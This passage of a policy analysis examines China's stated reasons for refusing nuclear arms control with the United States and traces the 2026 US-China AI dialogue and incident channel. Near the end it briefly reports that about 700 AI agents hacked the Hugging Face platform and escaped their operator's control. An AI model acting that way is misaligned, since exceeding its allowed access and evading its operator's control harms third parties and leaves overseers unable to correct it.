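| P5 process | The other four recognised nuclear powers | Explanations of its doctrine | No |
| Statement of January 2022 | The same four | A shared principle and a promise not to target them | A political promise that nobody can check |
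| Notice of its September 2024 missile test | The United States, France and others it chose | Warning of one launch | No |
| Launch-notification agreement | Russia | Warning of the launches it covers | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | Access to declared sites | Yes |

China's preferred forum is the P5 process. The white paper credits a January 2019 conference in Beijing with restarting the process after a deadlock, and says China led the five in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. China also coordinated the group from August 2024 to August 2025, so it was organising nuclear talks that included the United States within weeks of suspending arms control consultations with Washington.

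These talks commit the participants to little. At a typical session in July 2021, officials of roughly Fu's rank discussed strategic stability and the next review conference by video, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published one paragraph about it. The five met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to anonymous diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but none of the governments has said what they discussed. Daryl Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today that the process had produced no tangible results on arms control.

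The format suits Beijing because it places China alongside Britain and France, the countries Fu wanted it compared with, and lets China raise its concerns about American weapons. In January 2022 China's Foreign Ministry said that the five should discuss missile defence, outer space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear policy.

That month the five leaders jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. Fu told CGTN that the text took two years. He said China had pushed for it while the first Trump administration showed no interest, and that Biden's team later agreed, followed by Britain and France. Fu is a Chinese official crediting China, but his account is consistent with the white paper. The five also reaffirmed that they did not target their weapons at one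 another or anyone else. Fu called this a confidence-building measure that reduced the danger of an accidental launch. The measure is modest, since crews can retarget a modern missile quickly without other countries knowing. Seven weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin soon put his nuclear forces on a higher alert.

Launch notices are more concrete, because the recipient can see whether the missile flies as announced. China already gives Russia such notices under an agreement signed in 2009, so it cannot believe that they expose its deterrent to unacceptable danger. Russia and the United States have a similar agreement, but there is none between China and the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Beijing voluntarily notified Washington of a second Pacific test in 2026 while still rebuffing calls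 for a standing arrangement. (It describes both tests as submarine launches. The white paper identifies the 2024 missile as an intercontinental one and does not mention a submarine, so the details of the 2026 test also need care.)

According to the white paper, Beijing's general reason for preferring voluntary steps is that the nuclear powers differ too much in forces, policies and circumstances for any one risk-reduction measure to suit them all. The paper also calls it "hypocritical" to create crises while asking others to reduce nuclear risks, and says that preventing crises should come first. Applied to Taiwan, this position is close to the political-atmosphere condition, since Beijing would want Washington to change its conduct there before the two countries agreed on how to manage a crisis.

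### The alleged test of 2020 and the quiet contacts of 2026

In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020. The alleged yield was equivalent to ten tons of TNT, about 1/1,500 of the Hiroshima bomb's. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests sets no minimum yield, so even an explosion that small would break the ban. China has not ratified the treaty, which has never entered into force.

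China denied the charge in February, and had said it was observing its testing moratorium before the accusation became public. Fu told Kommersant in October 2020, four months after the alleged test, that China had "maintained our moratorium on nuclear testing", and the November 2025 white paper says that China has always honoured the moratorium. These statements cannot settle whether China tested, because a government that had tested secretly would say the same.

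Arms Control Today reports that Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation at a public event in New York on 8 October 2026 and argued that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify a ban on explosions of every size. If he is right, the system can neither clear China nor independently confirm the US accusation.

US and Chinese officials were talking despite the accusation, while the 2024 suspension was still in force. US officials told the Wall Street Journal on 24 September that the administration had been quietly discussing both the alleged test and China's growing arsenal with Beijing. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that such meetings took place on the sidelines of international gatherings, but mentions only the testing allegation as their subject. The evidence that the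 two sides discussed the size of China's arsenal is therefore weaker than the evidence that they met.

On 6 October CNN reported that the Trump administration had discussed visits by each side to the other's nuclear test sites, and that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories. Three days later senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had made no such proposal, which left open whether the laboratory visits had been discussed. Neither account names an official, so it is impossible to say which is right. The idea would not have been new, since American and Chinese weapons laboratories ran exchanges in the 1990s, but laboratory visits would reveal little about a small explosion at a test site.

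On 1 May France, Britain and the United States also proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers discuss ways to detect nuclear tests of any yield, and American officials have said they support the idea. Its prospects looked poor after Yeaw's event, which several diplomats called "confrontational". The US mission to the UN had claimed in its invitation that the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against nuclear testing. The episode would have given Beijing a good reason to keep its own contacts private.

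### The Shenzhen declaration

Six weeks later Xi, Trump and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Their declaration has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, which is two sentences long in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

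The declaration set no date, named no officials and mentioned no limits. According to The Korea Times, Putin told reporters afterwards that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The subject of the dialogue, "proliferation", is also loose. It refers to weapons in other countries' hands, so the three governments could keep their promise by talking about North Korea and Iran without discussing Chinese warheads. Much of China's account of the November 2023 consultation was about nonproliferation.

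Kimball considers the text weaker than the January 2022 statement, in which the five leaders also affirmed a desire for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. The P5 process already gave the five a dialogue. He is right about the wording, but the three-country format is new. In the Kommersant interview, Fu had dismissed the American phrase "the three largest nuclear weapon states" as "a very ridiculous concept", insisting that there were two largest and no third. In Shenzhen, Xi hosted the United States and Russia and promised a nuclear dialogue among the three countries, without Britain or France.

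Xi avoided Fu's objection by describing the group differently. He called the three countries the "main victors of World War II", and the declaration identifies them as permanent members of the Security Council. China could therefore join the United States and Russia as an equal without accepting that its arsenal belonged in their class. It accepted the three-way format that Washington first proposed in 2019, but not the arms limitation talks it was meant for.

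Xi's remarks left some room for negotiation. He repeated China's old call for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons but, as Arms Control Today noted, left out the arsenal-size condition. He also asked for open channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. A crisis hotline like the one Washington proposed in 2023 would fit that description.

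But little can be inferred from the omission, because Chinese officials had repeated versions of the arsenal-size condition only five weeks earlier, and the host of a peace summit has obvious reasons not to reproach his guests. Xi also listed principles for relations among the three powers: mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, mutually beneficial cooperation and dialogue. The first three are almost exactly the terms on which Lin said in July 2024 that China would keep communicating about arms control. Xi added respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, which Beijing applies to Taiwan. China could cite these principles to justify suspending the new dialogue, as it suspended the old one.

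### A cut of 2,000 weapons?

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese reply was "okay", but "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He called this "a hard thing to do for me".

If Trump reported it correctly, the request is much smaller than the arsenal-size condition. By SIPRI's estimates, cutting 2,000 warheads from the total US inventory of 5,042 would be a reduction of about 40 per cent and would leave 3,042, still 4.9 times China's 620. Matching China's total would take a cut of 88 per cent. The request might also reduce the usable US stockpile by less than 2,000, because about 1,340 American warheads are already retired and awaiting dismantling. If those counted, only about 660 would have to come out of the usable stockpile. If China meant 2,000 usable warheads, the stockpile would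 fall from 3,700 to 1,700, less than three times China's.

Trump did not say which he meant, who had made the request or whether Russia would have to cut too. No American president is likely to give up 2,000 warheads if Russia gives up none. China's side of the bargain would also be hard to verify, because China has never published the number at which it would be promising to stop.

The claim rests on Trump's word, and neither the declaration nor Xi's published remarks contain it. He had been wrong in 2019 about China wanting a three-way deal, and Beijing was still ruling out disarmament negotiations a month before the summit. But the figure is specific, Trump admitted that he found the request difficult, and American officials had already described private talks about China's arsenal. The claim could reflect a real Chinese offer, a debating point from one of those talks, or Trump's own paraphrase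 of the demand for deep cuts.

### After the summit

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the meeting that the three countries would keep coordinating "at working level". Analysts at the European Council on Foreign Relations have suggested first steps, the easiest of which would be a three-way agreement on launch notices. China could also set up a round-the-clock centre for exchanging urgent messages, like those in the United States and Russia. A much more ambitious step would be a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the former New START limit, which China would be unlikely to exceed even if it filled all its silos. The analysts add that such a ceiling could prove unstable without inspections.

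A week after the summit, Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, told the Russian news site URA.RU that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, Bashinform reported on 26 November. He said the three foreign ministries could agree on further steps themselves.

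## How well the stated reasons explain the refusals

In Shenzhen, China promised a nuclear dialogue with the two countries it had declined to negotiate with since 2019. Chinese officials had given two main reasons for declining, the arsenal-size condition and the political-atmosphere condition. Each explains only part of what China did. The gap in warheads explains why China would refuse equal limits, but not why it left a hotline proposal unanswered. In July 2024, Lin Jian blamed arms sales to Taiwan, but in 2019 and 2020 the Foreign Ministry had argued mainly from arsenal size.

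But Lin's objection predates the arms sales of 2024. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army, raised it in a webinar on 22 October 2020 (transcript in Brookings, *Arms Control and Strategic Stability*, 2020). When the discussion turned to wider talks with Washington, she said the two countries needed "a better political atmosphere" and did not have one.

Analysts and officials have suggested at least four other explanations. China may want to finish its build-up before it bargains. It may fear that disclosure would help an enemy destroy its smaller force. Its leaders may see American arms control as a way to keep American superiority, or they may be withholding talks to gain leverage over Taiwan and trade. These explanations are compatible, and several of the people quoted below believe more than one.

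### Build first, bargain later

The main evidence for the build-up explanation is how fast the arsenal has grown. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing cites estimates of about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025 (Wu 2025, in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*). SIPRI's estimate for January 2020 was 320. Taken at face value, these figures mean that China added about 60 warheads between 2015 and 2020 and about 280 between 2020 and 2025, when Washington was asking for limits.

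Xi Jinping seems to have decided on a larger nuclear force before the US trilateral proposal took shape in April 2019. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) traces the decision through Xi's instructions to the armed forces. In December 2012 Xi told officers of the missile force to make it "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service in 2015 and told it to speed up its development in 2016. In 2018 he told the navy that its nuclear forces needed to "massively develop". If Zhao is right, a freeze in 2020 would have stopped the expansion near its start.

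General Yao made a similar argument about anti-satellite weapons, an area where China says it wants a treaty. She called it very sad that a country without the capability "cannot just persuade others to talk to a negotiating table". Her reasoning applies easily to warheads, though she was not discussing them.

One problem is that nobody knows when China's buildup would be complete. China describes its arsenal as the minimum it needs, but Arms Control Association's *The Security Paradox in China-U.S. Relations* points out that this minimum is not a fixed number, so Beijing can raise it without changing its public policy. Zhao thinks Xi wants the weapons largely for their political effect, to convince Washington that China's rise is irreversible and that the US should accommodate Beijing. That would make an end point even harder to define, because a planner can estimate how many warheads would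 survive a first strike, but not how many it would take to change attitudes in Washington.

In the spring of 2026, Zhao returned to the point in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs), writing that Beijing regards Washington's greater caution over Taiwan since Trump's return as "proof of concept". If Beijing believes its arsenal is already working, it has little reason to trade it away.

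But the build-up cannot be the original cause of the refusals. China was already asking the largest powers for drastic cuts in its 2010 white paper, when its own force was small and growing slowly. The build-up has given China more to lose by changing a position it already held.

### Did the United States provoke the build-up?

Many Chinese and some Western experts reply that China is expanding its nuclear arsenal because American weapons threaten its ability to retaliate. Li Bin, also of Tsinghua, told the Brookings webinar that the United States justifies its nationwide missile defence by the threat from North Korea, but that the system endangers China's deterrent too. An article in War on the Rocks explains the fear that, in a war, the United States might attack China's nuclear forces first and then use its interceptors against the few missiles that survived. A defence far too limited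 to stop a full Chinese strike might be able to stop those few.

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) found a broader version of this fear in Chinese-language sources. Chinese strategists increasingly believe that American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. They are also more worried that Washington might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, because the conventional balance is shifting and the United States has developed lower-yield warheads. The paper found only limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy. In *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan warn that inferring motives from capabilities alone can produce misleading worst-case assumptions.

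Before the missile silos were discovered in 2021, this was a common Western view. In *China and Nuclear Weapons*, Talmadge (2019) thought China was improving its forces mostly to make them survivable. Frank Rose, a former US assistant secretary of state, told the webinar that even doubling the arsenal to about 400 warheads would be largely consistent with that aim. China has since gone well past 400. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, accused "arms control enthusiasts" of playing down the build-up by treating it as a mere reaction. Defense Priorities, which favours a more restrained US foreign policy, still concluded after the discovery that Beijing wanted a secure deterrent and freedom from American coercion, especially over Taiwan.

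Zhao gives four reasons to doubt that American weapons were the main cause:

- American improvements were gradual, and China had not rushed to build warheads after Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983 or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002.
- Silos are not the most cost-effective answer to interceptors. Manoeuvring missiles or better decoys would do more for the money, and Russia, which has the same worry, chose to develop new delivery systems.
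- Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing that the deterrent was largely credible.
- China's state media dismissed the silos as windmills. If American weapons had driven the build-up, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

The first two arguments are weaker than they look. China was far poorer in 1983 and 2002 than in 2020, so it may have been unable to respond on this scale. Zhao also acknowledges that silos can help a force survive a disarming strike, and fear of such a strike is half of the concern that War on the Rocks describes. His argument is evidence against missile defence as the only cause, but not against missile defence combined with American strike weapons.

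The denials are harder to account for. Beijing has since become more vocal about missile defence. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned global missile shield, for upsetting the balance between offence and defence (Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*). But a 2025 project cannot have caused China to start building silos in 2020.

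The cause of the build-up matters to the refusals because it determines what Washington could offer. If China is responding to missile defence, the United States could offer to negotiate over interceptors, as War on the Rocks recommends. If Xi wants warheads for their political weight, a concession on interceptors would achieve little. Rose asked in 2020 what the United States was prepared to give China in exchange, and said he didn't know whether anyone in Washington had an answer.

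### Secrecy as protection

Fu Cong defended secrecy as protection for a small force. Alexander Savelyev, a researcher in Moscow, goes further in *Triangularity of Nuclear Arms Control*, an article in the journal AEI Insights. He thinks openness about the number and location of its missiles is the step China could least accept, although Western experts often suggest it as an easy first step.

A treaty on the US–Russian model would also forbid some of the ways China hides its weapons. The agreements of the 1970s barred each side from deliberately concealing weapons from the other's satellites, and the 1991 treaty required each side to give the other the coordinates of every silo for its long-range missiles. China shelters part of its force in tunnels and has used dummy silos. Savelyev argues that joining such a treaty would therefore change China's nuclear strategy, whatever limits the treaty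 set.

Commercial satellites have already found the new silos, but a Chinese declaration of how many were loaded, or an inspection of a few, would still make an attacker's job easier. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the researchers who identified the silos, suggested that China might be playing a "shell game" and not intend to fill them all. An attacker who did not know which silos held missiles would have to aim at all 320.

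That is a good reason to refuse inspections, but a poor one to refuse a conversation.

### Arms control as an American device

Wu gives the fullest Chinese account of this view. He writes that, from China's perspective, the superpowers have often used arms control to restrain its capabilities, and he traces this suspicion to the history of nuclear testing. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a partial test ban before it had a bomb. China signed the complete ban in 1996 after 45 tests, compared with 1,050 by the United States, and Wu says the treaty locked China's warhead technology at a low level. He concludes that Beijing learned to prioritize building weapons over reassuring others, and to keep its forces secret.

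Other Chinese commentators agree with parts of this. Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the contemporary nuclear order grew out of superpower efforts to "safeguard their hegemonic status while averting global catastrophe". Yao suspected that the Trump administration was using China "as an excuse to get itself out" of treaties. The Beijing expert whom Perkovich interviewed in 2019 described China's leaders as similarly wary. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), the same tradition appears in the November 2025 white paper, which presents China as "compelled" to build the bomb.

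But suspicion does not always lead to refusal. China signed the 1996 test ban despite the disadvantage Wu describes. Jiang wants the United States, Russia and China to set up bilateral dialogues to increase nuclear transparency. Wu wants Beijing to learn that risk reduction serves its own interests. He thinks Washington could help by accepting that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation, and by not trying to shame China into talks. Rose complained in 2020 that the Chinese appeared to have learned of the trilateral proposal from the Washington Post.

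### Talks as a bargaining chip

The bargaining-chip explanation appears more often as a suspicion than as a worked-out argument. Matthew Miller of the State Department came close to it in July 2024, when he accused China of following Russia in making arms control depend on other disputes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* lists refusing to separate nuclear issues from the wider relationship as one of China's standing positions. Neither shows that Beijing wants a particular concession in return for arms control.

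Zhao explains the same behaviour differently. He thinks Chinese officials want to settle the political relationship first because they believe the danger comes from it. Western experts use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first or to race. He says Chinese leaders use it for the whole relationship, and above all for American willingness to accept China's political system, coexist peacefully and respect its core interests. Biden and Xi may therefore have meant different things in 2021 when, by Jake Sullivan's account, they agreed to look at discussing "strategic stability".

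This is linkage, but it is not quite bargaining. A bargainer gives something up in return for a concession, and Washington could offer one by delaying an arms sale or cutting a tariff. It could not deliver acceptance of China's political system in a single transaction. The evidence that trade was a motive is especially thin. Lin did not mention tariffs when he explained the suspension, and Gregory Kulacki inferred them from Lin's vaguer complaints.

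### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows what China would have done in each of the four cases if that explanation alone accounted for its behavior, and whether it did so. The predictions are inferences, since few people who hold these views have stated them so precisely.

| Explanation | 2019–2020: refuses three-way limits, offers other talks | November 2023: attends once, leaves US proposals unanswered | July 2024: suspends the follow-up | November 2026: pledges dialogue without limits |
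|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal size (stated) | Refuse limits, accept other talks (fits) | Attend and accept a hotline (half fits) | Keep meeting (does not fit) | Accept dialogue without limits (fits) |
| Political atmosphere (stated) | Refuse all talks while relations are bad (does not fit) | Attend during a thaw and continue after a good summit (half fits) | Suspend over Taiwan (fits) | Refuse after a larger arms sale, or accept because relations are warmer (unclear) |
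| Build-up first | Refuse limits (fits) | Attend, reveal no plans, accept a hotline (half fits) | Keep meeting and stall (does not fit) | Accept dialogue without limits (fits) |
| Fear of disclosure | Refuse inspections and data exchanges (fits) | Attend, give no figures, accept a hotline (half fits) | Leave if the Americans press for figures (half fits) | Accept dialogue that requires no figures (fits) |
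| Arms control as a US device | Refuse a US-designed treaty (fits) | Stay away, or attend and accept nothing (fits) | Let the talks lapse (fits) | Avoid a format that Washington proposed (half fits) |
| Bargaining chip | Offer to join for a price on Taiwan or trade (does not fit) | Attend before a summit, then hold back (fits) | Suspend and name a price (half fits) | Promise a little in return for a concession (half fits) |

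The refusals of 2019–2020 are the best known of the four cases but the least informative, because four of the six explanations predict them. They count against the bargaining-chip explanation, because Fu's condition concerned American warheads, not Taiwan or tariffs. They also count against a strict version of the political-atmosphere explanation, since China offered talks among the five nuclear powers while its relations with the United States were bad.

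The US proposals of November 2023, which included a hotline, are a better test of the stated reasons, because neither the build-up nor secrecy gives China a reason to refuse a hotline. Li Bin had said in 2020 that if Washington brought concrete proposals on strategic stability, he didn't think China had "any reason to reject that", but China left these unanswered.

China's response seems to have depended on who was asking. It already notifies Russia of missile launches, and in November 2025 the two countries held what Russia's defence ministry called an in-depth discussion of risks to strategic stability. VTC News reported that both sides were satisfied with the discussion. So China does not object to such measures in themselves. Its refusals of US proposals are consistent with distrust of American arms control and with Zhao's view that Beijing wants a political settlement first.

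The distrust explanation has the best record in the table, partly because its prediction is so broad. It predicts that China will either stay away from talks or attend and accept nothing, which covers almost any outcome short of agreement. A standing launch-notification agreement with Washington would be strong evidence against it.

Only the two explanations based on Taiwan predict that China would cite arms sales, as it did in July 2024. But China had stopped engaging months earlier, and Lin did not say what concession would bring it back. Most likely, Beijing let the consultations lapse because it distrusted them or saw no use in them, and then used the lapse to press its case on Taiwan.

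The Shenzhen pledge fits the political-atmosphere condition better if the condition refers to the general state of relations rather than to arms sales, since a test based on arms sales should have kept China away after the $11 billion package. Zhao's Foreign Affairs article, written about six months before the summit, also supports the broader reading. He suggested that Xi might signal a willingness to resume broad security dialogues as part of stabilising relations with Washington, which is roughly what happened. He also thought Beijing was more open to proposals involving all five permanent members of the Security Council, whereas Xi accepted a group of three.

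The pledge is also consistent with Wu's account. He thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept risk reduction until they trust their forces to survive a first strike, and those forces have grown stronger. But relations with Washington warmed over the same period, and one vague promise is not enough to tell which change led to it. Trump's claim that China asked for a cut of 2,000 American weapons would be better evidence if it were confirmed, because a government determined to finish its build-up would not offer to stop in return for a cut that still left the United States far ahead.

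The arsenal-size condition is enough to explain why China refused limits, and China's build-up gives it a second reason, which its officials do not admit. Neither reason explains why China avoided consultations and risk reduction with the United States in particular. Distrust and the state of the political relationship explain that better, which makes Lin's general complaint about trust more believable than his specific one about arms sales.

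### What outsiders cannot know

All of this rests on behaviour and public statements, because China's leaders do not publish their deliberations. Perkovich wrote in 2019 that nobody outside the leadership circle knew what its main considerations were. Zhao's evidence for Xi's private views is second-hand, including an article by a professor at a missile force college and a Wall Street Journal report quoting a source close to Xi.

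Chinese nuclear experts are a limited guide to their government's reasons for refusing. In October 2020 Li Bin proposed that China promise not to seek parity with the United States, and said China was "comfortable" with a few hundred weapons. According to Fravel and colleagues, China began building its three silo fields that year. Li may still be right about parity, but Zhao reports that many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and that some still do not understand its military purpose. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao wrote more recently that many top officials are also uninformed about nuclear strategy.

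Fewer people can now explain the policy, too. Leveringhaus (2025), in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, describes how senior arms control experts have retired or lost influence under Xi, while younger scholars face closer political scrutiny of what they say to foreigners. Xi has also purged the commanders of the missile force, and Zhao thinks generals are now afraid to support anything as politically risky as arms control. China may therefore have been silent after November 2023 simply because no official below Xi wanted to recommend saying yes.

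China's refusals may not have a single motive. Zhao, replying to the American strategist Ashley Tellis in APLN's *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?*, warns against assuming that Chinese nuclear policy follows a coherent logic, and compares it with blunders such as the "zero COVID" policy. Fu and Lin may have believed the reasons they gave without knowing whether Xi shared them.

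## What the United States has asked of China on AI, and the answers

Washington has asked Beijing for much less information about AI than about nuclear weapons. Its one concrete proposal is that each government warn the other about serious AI incidents, and China agreed to that in outline in September 2026. American officials have also talked about comparing ways to test AI models and sought promises about military AI. No published account of the talks mentions a request for China's test results or for information about its computing power, although officials may have asked for either in private.

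### Five kinds of AI disclosure

AI disclosure, meaning information about AI that one government gives another, can range from a phone call after an accident to an inventory of data centres. The table lists five kinds and shows where each stood at the end of November 2026.

| What one government would tell the other | What it would reveal | Who has proposed it | China's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
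| Notice of a serious incident | That something went wrong, and perhaps what a model can do | The US government, on 20 September 2026 | Agreed to set up a channel |
| Methods of testing models | Which dangers a government looks for, and how | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 10 November that he expected an exchange | Nothing specific |
| Test results for a named model | What that model can do and where its safeguards fail | Researchers; no US request on record | None |
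| Computing power and training runs | How quickly a country could build stronger models | Researchers; no US request on record | None |
| Military uses | How far the armed forces rely on AI | The US government, but only as promises of human control | Yes for nuclear weapons in 2024; no public confirmation of a wider pledge in 2026 |

Two governments could share methods for testing AI models without either learning what the other's models can do. A method might be a set of tasks that shows whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the result would be how well a particular model did on them.

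A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons discloses very little, since it does not reveal which systems an army has. The table includes it because it is what Washington has publicly sought on military AI.

### The Geneva talks and the statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while China was declining a second nuclear consultation. Tarun Chhabra of the White House staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese delegation.

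Each government then published its own account. Adrienne Watson, a spokeswoman for the US National Security Council, said that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that its delegation had sternly objected to American restrictions on China in AI and that it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. American officials had told reporters before the talks that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, so the talks could not resolve China's main complaint.

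Neither account records a request for information. The delegations described their approaches to AI safety to each other, and no second round took place before Biden left office. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials think AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials agree, they have a reason to send delegates who say little.

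Washington made one specific request in the spring of 2024. On 2 May Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to leaving decisions on nuclear use to humans and never to AI, and he invited China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November, meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI. Both governments published the statement.

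China clearly agreed to this American request, but its promise gave Washington no new facts. Nobody outside China can check how a launch order travels through its command system. The promise also covers only the final decision, so software could still assess whether incoming missiles were real and present the result to a leader with minutes to act. That would matter more if China moved towards launching on warning, which the Pentagon expects it to do.

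### The American proposal of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a notice from Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing research centre. Around that time, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were in the lead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying the United States would put its own best practices and values in place and then "roll those out to the world". That plan is closer to exporting American rules than to asking China for information.

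Reuters reported in July that US and Chinese officials would meet in September for the two governments' first AI talks under Trump (relayed in Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. They also expected the United States to keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI.

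On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (AP, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). He also said the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", which comes close to a general request for AI disclosure. He did not explain how the mechanism would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and that a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

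Xinhua's account of the New York talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was mostly about trade. Despite its headline, it contained only one sentence on AI and did not mention an alert system. The Foreign Ministry had said just as little about what the Americans asked for at the 2023 nuclear consultation. But this time Beijing accepted the proposal within a week.

Bessent's explanation to Axios was that the Chinese "didn't realise how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so a criminal in China can use them as easily as one abroad. The explanation is plausible, but it is an American official's account of what Chinese officials think.

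The two countries reached the agreement despite a new dispute. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, but went ahead with the talks.

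### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, as Xi's visit ended, and China published its own the next day. The American wording below comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted and summarised in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

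| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
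| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two accounts match closely, unlike those of the 2023 nuclear consultation, and differ mainly in terminology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. According to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of it. China's list uses "AI" throughout, and on 28 September Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

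The two governments probably mean the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and a channel only for incidents involving those systems would rarely be used.

The two governments agree less about the purpose of the dialogue. Trump told reporters on 26 September that the Chinese wanted "to stop our progress", that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, and that he did not want to "integrate" AI work with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Guo, by contrast, wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing had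 made much the same request after Geneva.

On paper the dialogue is a consultation, because its only task is to exchange views. The incident channel is closer to the hotline that Washington proposed for nuclear crises in 2023, and China never gave a substantive answer to that. (China's September list also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that entry does not mention AI.)

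Nobody has said what would oblige either government to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Bessent has talked of future protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. His September proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, but neither government's list includes that qualification.

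A case from July shows how much the definition of "national security" matters. About 700 AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers worldwide share models, including Chinese ones. Under a narrow definition, Washington could have treated this as a matter between two companies, while a broad one would have required it to call Beijing about an American system that had escaped its operator's control. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and private companies run most of the advanced models in both countries.

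### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

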